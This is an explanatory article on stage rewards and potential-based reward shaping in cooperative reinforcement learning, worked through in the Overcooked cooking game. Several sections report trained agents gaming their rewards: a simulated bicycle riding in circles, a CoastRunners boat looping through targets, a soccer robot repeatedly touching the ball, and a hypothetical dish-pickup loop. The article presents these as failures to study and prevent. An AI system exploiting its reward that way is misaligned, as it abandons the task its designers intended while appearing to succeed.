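# Stage rewards in cooperative reinforcement learning, and why they are faded out during training

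## Why do teams of learning agents need rewards for intermediate stages?

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error to do a job together. The task's own reward can be so rare that agents acting more or less at random never receive it, and then they have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add stage rewards, which are small rewards for completing an intermediate step, such as putting an onion in a pot when the job is to serve soup. Stage rewards are a common form of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Many designers lower them to zero as training goes on, because these rewards can also mislead the team.

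### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (in a kitchen, the position of every cook, onion and pot), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is very often zero. The rule by which it chooses, usually a set of probabilities over the available actions, is its policy. One complete run of the task is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

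G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a payment of 20 that lies 100 steps in the future adds only about 7.3 to the return.

In a lecture at Edinburgh, Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote Richard Sutton and Michael Littman's "reward hypothesis", which says that everything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. If that is right, a designer who adds a reward for onions gives the agent, strictly speaking, a somewhat different goal.

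At the start of training, an agent has no information about which actions lead to reward, so it has to try different ones, which is called exploration. Much of the work on cooperative cooking uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower, and it limits how much each update can change the policy. A part of the system called the critic learns to estimate the expected return from each state. Agents usually train through self-play, partnered with copies of themselves or with other agents that learn alongside them.

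The update depends on actions turning out better or worse than the critic predicted. If every episode ends with a return of zero, the critic soon predicts zero everywhere, no action turns out better or worse than predicted, and the update has no information about which actions to favor. The course notes *Reward shaping* describe rewards as sparse when few combinations of state and action lead to a nonzero reward. The problem is worst early in learning, before the agent has any reason to prefer one action to another.

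### The soup kitchen

The standard example is a cooking game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in order to study how well trained agents cooperate with people. Two cooks move about a small grid that contains onion dispensers, dish dispensers, one or more pots, counters and a place to serve. Each cook has six actions: move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. To earn anything the pair must do the following:

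1. Carry three onions, one at a time, to a pot.
2. Wait 20 steps while the soup cooks.
3. Fetch a dish.
4. Put the soup in the dish.
5. Carry it to the serving area.

Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work. This is the sparse reward, and designers judge the team by it. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over episodes of 400 steps, which is long enough to deliver many soups. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) also gives 20 points for each delivery as its only task reward.

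Small rules make the game harder than the recipe suggests. *Overcooked*, a programming tutorial, describes some that its writer found by playing: if both cooks step towards the same square, neither moves, and cooks can only pass objects to each other by putting them down on a counter. The floor plan also affects the difficulty. In the kitchen called Cramped Room, either cook can do every job, and the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room, and neither cook can serve a soup alone.

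Some versions use tomatoes instead of onions, and some require an extra "interact" to start the cooking. The stage rewards also vary considerably, which matters most for this report.

### One reward, two cooks

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal description of a cooperative task. Each of n agents chooses an action based on what it observes, and the actions together determine the next state. A single reward function applies to the whole team, so no agent has a reward of its own. Training tries to maximise the expected discounted return, J(π₁, …, πₙ), which is a function of all the agents' policies.

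This creates two problems of credit. The first is temporal credit, the question of which earlier step earned the reward. An onion put in the pot at step 15 may be essential to a soup served at step 90, but 75 steps of walking, waiting and bumping into the other cook come between them, and all of those steps precede the same 20 points. The learner can separate the useful actions from the idle ones only by comparing many episodes, some with soup and some without.

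Agent credit is the question of which agent earned the reward. A cook that stands in the corner while its partner makes the soup receives the same 20 points as the partner, and PPO will make standing in the corner more likely if the return was higher than the critic predicted. Carroll and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained agents with an already competent model of a human player. In most kitchens, the agents never learned to play well and left the model to earn the reward alone. Starting with self-play and gradually introducing the human model helped. The problem did not arise in Forced Coordination, where no soup can be made if either cook is idle.

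But both problems presuppose that a reward has arrived and needs dividing up. A team of beginners has a more basic difficulty.

### How often does random play make a soup?

A rough calculation shows the scale of it. Leave out the cooking, which takes only patience, and a soup requires six things: a first onion in the pot, a second, a third, a dish, the soup in the dish, and the delivery. Suppose that cooks who act at random manage each of these with a chance of 5% per episode, given that they have managed the ones before. The 5% is an invented figure and not a measurement. The chance of the whole chain is then

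0.05⁶ ≈ 0.0000000156,

or about 1.6 soups in 100 million episodes. The first onion, by contrast, goes into the pot in one episode out of 20.

In one set of runs, Carroll and colleagues trained each agent for between 5 and 11 million steps, depending on the kitchen. Eleven million steps is 27,500 episodes of 400 steps each. On the invented odds, cooks who acted at random in all of those episodes would put a first onion in the pot in nearly 1,400 of them, and would have about one chance in 2,300 of ever delivering a soup. Without stage rewards, the cooks would keep acting randomly or nearly so, because they would receive no reward that could change their policy.

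A stage reward changes the arithmetic. If the first onion pays, the cooks receive something after about 20 episodes, and PPO can start making that onion more likely. Once they place it reliably, the second onion is the thing that happens one time in 20, and so on down the chain. In the ideal case the waiting times add up where before they multiplied: six waits of 20 episodes come to 120, against 20⁶, or 64 million, for the first complete soup by luck. (The 120 leaves out the episodes that the cooks need to learn each stage after they have stumbled on it, which in practice will be most of the training.)

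The conclusion depends heavily on the invented figure. At 20% per stage, the full chain succeeds about once in 15,600 episodes, which is slow but feasible in a long run. At 50%, it succeeds once in 64, and the team could probably learn from deliveries alone. Real stages also aren't independent or equally hard, since a cook who has just filled a pot is already standing next to it. So there is no general rule that a cooperative task needs stage rewards. The need grows quickly with the number of stages that must all go right before the team earns any reward. A second cook can make learning harder, because with six actions each there are 36 joint actions at every step, and in a kitchen like Forced Coordination the two cooks' actions have to fit together to be useful.

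The game itself is not very hard, and the main obstacle is making the first soup. An agent that can make one soup can learn to make many. Gessler and colleagues' self-play pairs average 259 points in Cramped Room, about 13 soups an episode, and 163 points, or about eight soups, in the larger Counter Circuit.

### What the stages pay

Carroll and colleagues reward agents for placing an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup is cooking, and picking up the soup with a dish. They say they add these rewards to speed up training, but their paper does not give the point values.

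Later software and papers commonly give 3 points for an ingredient in the pot, 3 for a dish and 5 for a soup. The tutorial *Overcooked* reprints code with these values from PantheonRL, a package for training agents with partners, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) lists them from JaxMARL, a widely used library of multi-agent tasks. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) also has 3 for the dish and 5 for the ready soup. With these values, agents earn 3 × 3 + 3 + 5 = 17 points for a three-onion soup before anyone serves it.

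These values are a convention, not part of the game. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), the only stage reward is 1 point for each tomato in the pot, and *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses the same rule. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take in both images and text, gives 2 points per event and only 10 for a delivery. Its stage points count towards a model's score, so they measure progress rather than serve as a temporary aid to learning.

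| Version | Ingredient in pot | Dish | Soup in dish | Stage total per soup | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 3 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| *VS-Bench* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* | 1 | none | none | 3 | 20 |

With the common values, stage rewards make up 17 of the 37 points that a soup earns at full shaping. With tomatoes at 1 point each, they make up 3 of 23. Agents trained on Overcooked "with shaped rewards" in two different papers may therefore have had quite different incentives.

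The conditions for earning these rewards also differ. Carroll and colleagues, and later Gessler and colleagues, reward picking up a dish only while a pot is cooking, presumably because a dish is useful only if there will be soup to put in it. *VS-Bench* requires only that a pot contain onions. Gessler and colleagues, whose kitchens have more than one recipe, also require the action to fit the current order, so putting the wrong vegetable in the pot earns nothing.

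Stage rewards help with temporal credit because they arrive at the moment of the useful action. Whether they help with agent credit depends on which agent receives them. The PantheonRL code, as the tutorial's writer repaired it, looks up the stage rewards of only one of the two cooks, adds them to the team's reward and gives the sum to both. When the other cook fills a pot, neither cook receives a stage reward. In *VS-Bench* the stage points go into a common return, which treats the cooks evenly but doesn't show which of them placed the onion. Only a stage reward that goes to the cook who acted addresses agent credit directly, and the two cooks then no longer have identical rewards.

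### Where the idea comes from

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner rewarded pigeons for successive approximations of behaviours they would never have produced unprompted. He first rewarded any turn towards the target, then only a step towards it, and eventually only the full act. Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto applied the method to artificial learners in *Shaping as a Method for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* (1992), where the learner works through a series of easier versions of a behaviour before learning the one the designer wants.

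A pigeon trainer watches the bird and keeps adjusting what counts as good enough. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), this constant adjustment may be practical, or even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but it is unclear whether it is practical or desirable with robots and algorithms. Designers of learning systems more often write the extra rewards into the code before training begins.

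Maja Matarić used intermediate rewards in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) to train a team of mobile robots to forage, which meant finding small pucks and bringing them home. She rewarded the robots for events along the way, such as grasping a puck, instead of giving a single reward for a completed trip. She also added what she called progress estimators, which rewarded a robot for getting closer to its current goal.

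The Overcooked code can reward cooks for events involving onions, dishes and soups, and it has three settings that reward a cook for being near the dish dispenser, the pot or the soup. PantheonRL leaves all three at zero. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) allows any weight from 0 to 10 for these settings and for the event rewards, so that different agents are trained with different incentives in the same kitchen.

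## How can a stage reward change what the agents learn to do?

If a cook earns a point for every step it spends near the pot, it can keep collecting points by standing there. Rewards for events carry a similar risk if an agent can trigger the event repeatedly without making progress on the job, because repeating the event may earn more points than doing the job. This happens in two ways, which call for different remedies.

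In the first, the stage rewards change which policy is best. The agents train on the sum of two returns,

J_shaped(π) = J_sparse(π) + α · J_stage(π),

where π stands for the policies of the whole team, and α, the shaping weight, is the number that multiplies the stage rewards before they are added (1 at full strength). A team that never delivers a soup has a J_sparse of zero. If its J_stage is large enough, its total is still the highest available, and a perfect learner would end up with that policy.

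In the second, delivering soup still earns the most, but PPO, which changes the policy in small steps, doesn't learn to do it. Suppose a pair has learned to fill two pots, for 18 points, and does little afterwards. To earn more, one cook has to start fetching dishes, but its early attempts may mostly block the partner who is carrying onions. If those attempts lower the average return, PPO makes them rarer. The pair's policy is then a local optimum, better than every policy close to it but not the best overall.

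*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent* warns that, without careful balance, agents may get trapped in local optima and deviate from the original optimal policy. These two failures respond differently to more training. A longer run or more exploration may get a team out of a local optimum. But if the shaped reward makes the wrong behaviour optimal, a better learner will only find that behaviour sooner.

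### Rewards for going in circles

The best-known case is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance and drive to a goal at the same time. They first rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that a bicycle is very stable on circles of a certain size, so the agent could keep earning the reward with little risk of falling.

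Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each step loses the agent 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. After a little more than a hundred of these round trips, the agent has earned more than it would have by going to the goal, and it can continue indefinitely. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the round trip loses 2 points, so the agent no longer gains by repeating it. The 1999 paper generalises this fix into a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

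In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues measured the effect in a minimal version of the bicycle problem. Their agent starts in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid and has to reach the opposite corner. An episode ends there or after 10,000 steps. The agent gets a bonus of 1 point for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. They ran the experiment 50 times, for 100 episodes each. The agent with this bonus got worse over time because it found a loop that let it collect the bonus repeatedly.

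Stepping right and left forever is worth more to the agent than going to the goal. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that does this collects 1 point every second step, for a discounted total of about 50. The direct route takes 38 moves and totals about 32, if reaching the goal itself gives 1 point. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) later found a flaw in Harutyunyan and colleagues' remedy, but it doesn't affect the result for the plain bonus.

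An extra reward can change which behaviour is optimal without doing visible damage. In a second experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart and rewarded it for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. An agent that holds the pole perfectly upright earns none of this extra reward, so it can earn more by keeping the pole wobbling and correcting it. But the task only requires keeping the pole from falling, and the plain bonus did much less harm here than on the grid.

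Two more cases involve rewards for events. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, the lecture slides from Brown University, describes a robot soccer player whose designers reward it for getting the ball, since a player without the ball cannot score. The agent "vibrates", touching the ball again and again, and never tries to score. Parr gives no measurements, so the case illustrates the mechanism and says little about how often it occurs. (He also tells the bicycle story with a reward for balancing in place of the reward for driving towards the goal, which is not how Randløv and Alstrøm describe their experiment.)

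A game's own score can have the same effect. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, targets along the course give points, and an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 scored higher by looping through three of them than by finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests that a very small amount of feedback on the agent's behaviour might have prevented this. It also suggests training on many similar games, so that an agent could infer that finishing usually matters, but notes that this inference could be wrong.

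### A dish loop, worked through

The same thing could happen in the kitchen. Suppose, as a simplification, that a cook earns 3 points whenever it picks up a dish, with no conditions attached. It can pick one up, put it on the counter and pick it up again, which takes 2 steps per payment. For any cycle that pays b points at the end of every k steps, the discounted return is

b(γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + γ³ᵏ + …) = b × γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ).

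With γ at 0.99, the dish loop is worth

3 × 0.9801 / 0.0199 = 147.8.

Now suppose that the pair makes a soup every 40 steps, for 20 points plus the usual 17 in stage rewards, and that all 37 points arrive at the end of each cycle. That is worth

37 × 0.669 / 0.331 = 74.8.

So one cook repeating the dish loop earns about twice as much as two cooks making soup, even though the team delivers nothing. If both cooks repeat the loop and their points go into a common return, that return is about 296.

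The comparison slightly undervalues soup-making, because the rewards for the onions arrive before the end of the cycle. But even if all 37 points arrived at the start of each cycle, soup-making would be worth only 112, still less than the loop. Discounting favours quick rewards, but the loop earns more even without it. In an undiscounted episode of 400 steps, the loop collects 600 points and ten soups bring 370.

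The loop's value depends heavily on how long it takes, however. In the actual game, a cook has to face an object before using it. If only taking a fresh dish from the dispenser earned the reward, the cook would have to take the dish, turn to a counter, put it down and turn back, which takes 4 steps. The loop would then be worth 73.1, slightly less than the soup's 74.8. Making soup faster also raises its value. Gessler and colleagues' pairs made a soup about every 31 steps in Cramped Room, and at that pace 37 points per soup are worth about 101, still well below the two-step loop. Lowering the shaping weight far enough makes soup the better choice.

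A beginner is also likely to find the loop before it learns to make soup. A cook facing a counter with a dish on it only has to press "interact" repeatedly. A soup requires a long chain of steps in the right order, so by the time the pair first makes one, PPO may already have made the dish loop a firm habit.

### When the best policy is still to make soup

Reports of real cases often don't give enough information to tell the two failures apart. Bielefeld University's *Cooperative Cuisine and Reinforcement Learning* describes training a single agent in Cooperative Cuisine, a cooking simulator with more varied kitchens than Overcooked, including cutting boards and a trash can. The developers consider intermediate rewards crucial because a meal can take up to 20 moves, but they advise keeping them small compared with the final reward. The cutting board was a major challenge, especially when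 a meal needed several cut ingredients. The agent could "become fixated on cutting tasks" and then struggle with other actions, such as cooking.

The developers give no reward values for this case. If the agent could keep earning points for each ingredient it cut, cutting may have been the best policy under the shaped reward. If it could earn only a few points this way, it more likely learned early on to cut but never got good at what comes next. The developers also found that PPO could make good progress and then plateau, which would fit the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

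To check whether stage rewards are causing an agent's poor behaviour, the designer can compare the agent's return with that of a simple script or a person doing the job properly, counting stage rewards in both. If the agent earns more than the demonstration while doing the job worse, the rewards are at fault. If it earns less, it has failed to find a behaviour that earns more, and changes to exploration or training may be enough. The test requires only a competent demonstration, which is easy to provide for a task like making soup.

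*Overcooked Project*, an undated student project, reports a milder outcome. The students added rewards for intermediate steps. The pair exploited these rewards early in training but eventually learned that delivering soups brought the highest total. Longer training would not correct the behavior caused by the unguarded dish reward described above, because with that reward, delivering soups does not bring the highest total.

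### Guards against repeated collection

The simplest way to keep agents from repeating a stage just to collect its reward is to reward it only once. The checkpoint rewards used in simulated football, which reward a team for bringing the ball closer to the opponent's goal, work this way. In a kitchen, the limit has to be once per soup, since a pair that makes ten soups needs thirty onions. A limit of once per episode would still help with the first soup, which is the hardest to discover, but it would leave the later ones without any stage rewards. The agent should also be able to observe whether a stage has already been rewarded. Otherwise the same action in what looks like the same situation earns 3 points one time and nothing the next, and the critic can only learn an average.

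Another guard is to reward a step only when it is useful. Carroll and colleagues, for example, reward a dish pickup only if a soup is cooking. With that condition alone, a cook could repeat the four-step loop during the 20 steps that a soup takes to cook and collect five dish rewards, or 15 points. If the condition also held once the soup was ready, the cook could leave the soup in the pot and collect rewards for the rest of the episode. The public Overcooked code prevents this with two further conditions. It gives no reward for a dish pickup if there is already a dish on a counter, or if the cooks are already holding as many dishes as there are pots in use. The game has no trash can, so a cook who picks up a dish it doesn't need can only put it on a counter, which switches the reward off.

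The other two common rewards, for putting onions in a pot and for taking soup out, need less protection because the rules of the game limit them. A cook cannot take an onion back out of a pot, and a pot holds only three, so the cooks have to remove the finished soup before they can earn more from onions in that pot. A soup leaves its pot only once, so each soup brings at most three onion rewards and one soup reward. The dish reward depends on whether the dish is useful. The code has no general limit on how much a cook can earn from stage rewards in an episode, so a designer who adds a new reward has to work out separately whether an agent could repeat it.

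A third approach is to penalize the agent for undoing a step, as in Klassen's repaired example. This is necessary when there is a trash can, because an agent can cut a tomato, throw it away and earn the reward again with a fresh one. Bielefeld University's developers found the size of the penalty hard to set. The agent may throw things away unnecessarily if the penalty is too small, but a large penalty can discourage it from learning at all. An untrained agent often throws things away by accident, so with a large penalty it may learn that it is safest not to pick anything up.

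### When each cook earns its own points

The effects described so far can occur with a single agent. In a team, giving each stage reward only to the cook who did the work helps assign credit to the right agent, but the cooks then have different rewards to maximize.

If agents are rewarded individually, they may race for the rewarded step. Suppose the pot has room for one more onion and both cooks are carrying one. With a common reward, it doesn't matter who adds the onion, and the other cook does better to prepare the next step. With individual rewards, whoever arrives first earns 3 points and the other earns nothing, so both have a reason to hurry to the pot, where they may block each other. The usefulness conditions can make this worse, because when one pot is in use, only the first dish earns a reward.

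Agents can easily neglect helpful actions that earn them no stage reward. In Forced Coordination, the onions and dishes are on one side of the counter and the pots and serving area are on the other, so one cook has to pass everything across. With individual rewards at the usual values, that cook earns 3 of the 17 stage points per soup, for picking up the dish, and its partner earns the other 14. Passing an onion earns the first cook nothing until the pair delivers a soup, so the stage rewards hardly reduce the original difficulty for this cook. Its partner can't earn anything from onions until some are on the counter. A common reward, which gives both cooks the points for every stage, works better here because the first cook receives 3 points each time its partner uses an onion, only a few steps after passing it.

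Individual rewards can also encourage a cook to leave work to its partner. A cook that has just put a soup in a dish already has its 5 points for that step, and it will get the 20 for delivery even if its partner carries the soup. Suppose the delivery trip takes as long as putting two onions in the next pot. In that time, the cook that makes the trip earns 20 points, while the one that stays earns 26, 20 for the delivery and 6 for the onions. Each would rather be the one that stays, but if both stay, the soup remains on the counter. With a common return, both would receive 26, and neither would have a reason to avoid the trip.

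Common rewards don't completely solve this. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem that Matthew Hausknecht had observed in 2016. If one agent learns a reasonable policy first, its teammate is discouraged from exploring, because its experiments might interfere with what already works. A designer therefore has to choose between individual rewards, which can give the cooks conflicting goals, and common rewards, which may teach one of them very little.

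*Effects of Shaping a Reward on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes a related difficulty in keepaway soccer, where a team tries to keep the ball away from its opponents. It is hard to divide the reward fairly according to each player's contribution, and hard to decide when to give a reward because the game has no explicit goal. In the paper's experiments, shaping had a major effect on how the agents behaved.

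Liu and colleagues also worked with simulated soccer, in teams of two. They gave each player simple individual rewards to help it explore, but acknowledge that these rewards do not themselves encourage cooperation and would produce degenerate behaviour if badly scaled. Early in training, the players just chased the ball. The training method adjusted the weights of the rewards according to which agents won matches, and over time it shifted the emphasis from the individual rewards to the match result. Meanwhile, the players began to play more cooperatively and take account of the other players.

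## Which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

In Klassen's row of four positions, round trips stopped being profitable once each step back cost the agent as much extra as a step forward earned. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a general recipe. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher the more promising the state looks. Whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, it receives

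F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the task's own reward. This is potential-based shaping. The 1999 theorem concerns a single agent, so for the moment the two cooks count as one agent that chooses both cooks' actions.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that if the shaping reward has this form, the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original. This property is usually called policy invariance. It holds for every potential function, even a poorly chosen one, and the designer doesn't need to know how the task moves from one state to the next.

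They also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have this form, there is at least one combination of dynamics and task rewards under which it misleads, so that a policy can be optimal in the shaped task but not in the original. In their words, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also harmless.)

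According to the course notes *Reward shaping*, Evan Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method", and also described changes to a task's dynamics that preserve the optimal policy. The partial converse, according to the notes, came from the 1999 paper.

### Why the payments cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its first three shaping payments, each with the discount that applies to it, are

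γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on the first line and loses it again on the second. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) one line later. After N steps, everything between the two ends has cancelled, and the total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, and γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then the first term goes to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state.

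The rest of the proof uses Q-values. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Shaping changes the return of every possible continuation from s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it changes the average by that amount too. This is true of every policy, and therefore of the best one:

Q*(shaped)(s, a) = Q*(original)(s, a) − Φ(s)

An optimal policy chooses the action with the highest Q*. Potential-based shaping subtracts the state's potential from the Q* of every action in that state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. If two actions are worth 30 and 25 in a state with a potential of 17, they are worth 13 and 8 after shaping.

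Klassen derives the same identity from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Since the identity holds for all policies, shaping also preserves near-optimal ones. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best without shaping still falls 2 points short with it. Because the shaping rewards cancel along every path, it doesn't matter how much of the state the agent can see. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to an agent with a limited view, whose designer calculates the potential from the full map.

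### What the converse rules out

A simplified argument for the converse starts with an arbitrary shaping reward F. Suppose that, for each state s, every route from s to the end of the task yields the same discounted total of shaping reward, and call that total −Φ(s). A route that begins with a step to s′ yields F(s, s′) immediately and a total of −Φ(s′) from s′ onward, which is discounted by γ because it starts one step later. So −Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the potential-based form F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

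If F does not have that form, there must therefore be a state from which two routes collect different totals of shaping reward, say 5 and 4. We can then build a task in which these are the only two routes, and the route with 4 earns half a point more from the task's own rewards. An agent that maximises the sum of the task and shaping rewards will take the route with 5, which is the worse one for the task.

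Stage rewards can change the best policy even when nobody loops to collect a reward twice for the same work. Suppose that a kitchen accepts soups with one onion or three, and that each earns 20 points. The pair needs 35 steps for a one-onion soup and 40 for a three-onion soup. With γ at 0.99 and all points arriving at the end of each cycle, repeated deliveries alone are worth 47.4 for one-onion soups and 40.4 for three-onion soups. The usual flat stage rewards add 11 points to each one-onion soup and 17 to each three-onion soup. The totals become 73.5 and 74.8, so the three-onion soup is now the better choice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that a one-time milestone bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which course of events the agent prefers.

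The converse still allows flat stage rewards to leave the best policy unchanged in some kitchens. If there is only one recipe, and the code prevents agents from repeating a stage for its reward, each soup earns 37 points instead of 20, and the fastest way to make soup may well remain the best policy. But the designer has to check this for each kitchen, and it may no longer hold after someone adds a recipe or a trash can.

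*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner et al., 2022) shows that potential-based shaping remains the only added reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, even given certain kinds of knowledge about the dynamics. Other changes to the reward are also safe for a single, fully specified task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of such a task.

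In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) argues that the converse does not mean every useful shaping reward must be potential-based, and reviews several alternatives that leave the best policy unchanged under extra conditions. One is generalised reward matching, which Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024 for episodic tasks. It allows arbitrary bonuses as long as it subtracts each one in full, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends.

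### An advance on the soup

In the kitchen, the simplest potential is 3 while a cook holds a dish and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, picking up the dish earns 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97. Putting it down on the next step earns 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is −2.97 after discounting. The two rewards cancel, so the loop that was worth 147.8 points under the flat reward is now worth zero, however often the cook repeats it.

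Holding on to the dish doesn't help either. Each further step with the dish in hand gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, and an endless series of these also adds up to −2.97 after discounting. The size of the potential makes no difference. Even with an absurdly high potential of 1,000, the cook gains 990 for picking up the dish and loses the same amount, after discounting, if it never does anything useful with the dish.

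A potential for the whole recipe could rise by the usual stage values and reach 17 when a cook holds a plated soup. After delivery it returns to 0, assuming a single pot that is empty again by then. The pair then earns the following:

| Event | Potential before | Potential after | Points with flat stage rewards | Points with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First onion in pot | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.97 |
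| Second onion | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.94 |
| Third onion | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2.91 |
| Dish picked up | 9 | 12 | 3 | 2.88 |
| Soup in dish | 12 | 17 | 5 | 4.83 |
| Delivery | 17 | 0 | 20 | 3.00 |

On delivery, the pair receives 20 points from the task and the shaping subtracts 17, because the stage rewards have already given the cooks most of the 20 points while they were working. Between events, the shaping also subtracts 1% of the current potential per step, which comes to about 1.8 points if a full pot cooks for 20 steps before anyone fetches a dish.

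Agents keep flat stage rewards, so a soup earns 37 points in total. If the stage rewards come from a potential instead, a soup's discounted return is exactly that of the delivery alone. In the kitchen with two recipes, the totals therefore stay at 47.4 and 40.4, and the quick soup remains the better choice.

The cook still has reason to deliver the soup, even though the delivery itself now earns only about as much as an onion. A cook that holds a plated soup without delivering it loses 0.17 points every step, and putting the soup down and abandoning it is 20 points worse than delivering it, before discounting.

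### The same discount factor in both places

The shaping rewards cancel only if the shaping formula uses the same γ that the agent uses to discount its rewards. Designers sometimes leave γ out of the formula and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the agent discounts with γ = 0.99, it then gains 3 for picking up a dish and loses 2.97, after discounting, for putting it down, so each round of the dish loop gains 0.03. Repeated forever, the loop has a total discounted reward of about 1.5.

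Leaving out γ has the same effect as adding a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step. In the kitchen this is at most 0.17 points a step, while delivering a soup every 40 steps averages 0.5, so the mistake would probably do little damage. It would be serious with a larger potential. If a plated soup had a potential of 100 and everything else had none, a pair could earn 1 point a step by holding a finished soup indefinitely, which is better than delivering it.

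In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to carry items through a simulated factory with a five-by-five grid of machines. They used a γ of 1 in the shaping reward, but their learning algorithms used 0.95 in most experiments. They acknowledge that the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the two values are equal, but they consider the practical effect of the mismatch negligible, "at least in our case", because of a further experiment in which both values were 1.

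This is weak evidence, because the further experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor. It also added emergency signals and had a different number of agents from some of the others. In addition, Ritz and colleagues express the whole task through the potential, with no separate task reward. If the values of γ matched and the potential were zero at the end, the rewards would cancel for every policy, making all policies equally good. Their result is therefore of very little use for judging how much harm a mismatch does when a designer adds shaping to a task reward.

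### What happens when the episode ends

The cancellation leaves one term, γᴺΦ(s_N), where s_N is the state in which the agent stops. This term vanishes in an endless task but may remain in an episodic one. It can then change the best policy, because the agent's actions can influence where it stops.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering one earns 100 points and entering the other earns nothing, but the designer has given the good state a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for going to the good state and 1,000γ for going to the worthless one. It therefore prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it is in nearly all practical uses.

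The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The final transition then cancels any shaping reward left over from earlier steps. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the final shaping reward to zero instead, but this doesn't work because the states just before the end can also have misleading potentials. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that don't end there.

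The requirement can be relaxed slightly, because the leftover term only has to be independent of the agent's actions. Grześ shows that, without discounting, any constant potential shared by all final states leaves the best policy unchanged. With discounting, this still holds if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent can influence when the episode ends, it can also influence the constant's discounted value, which may change the best policy.

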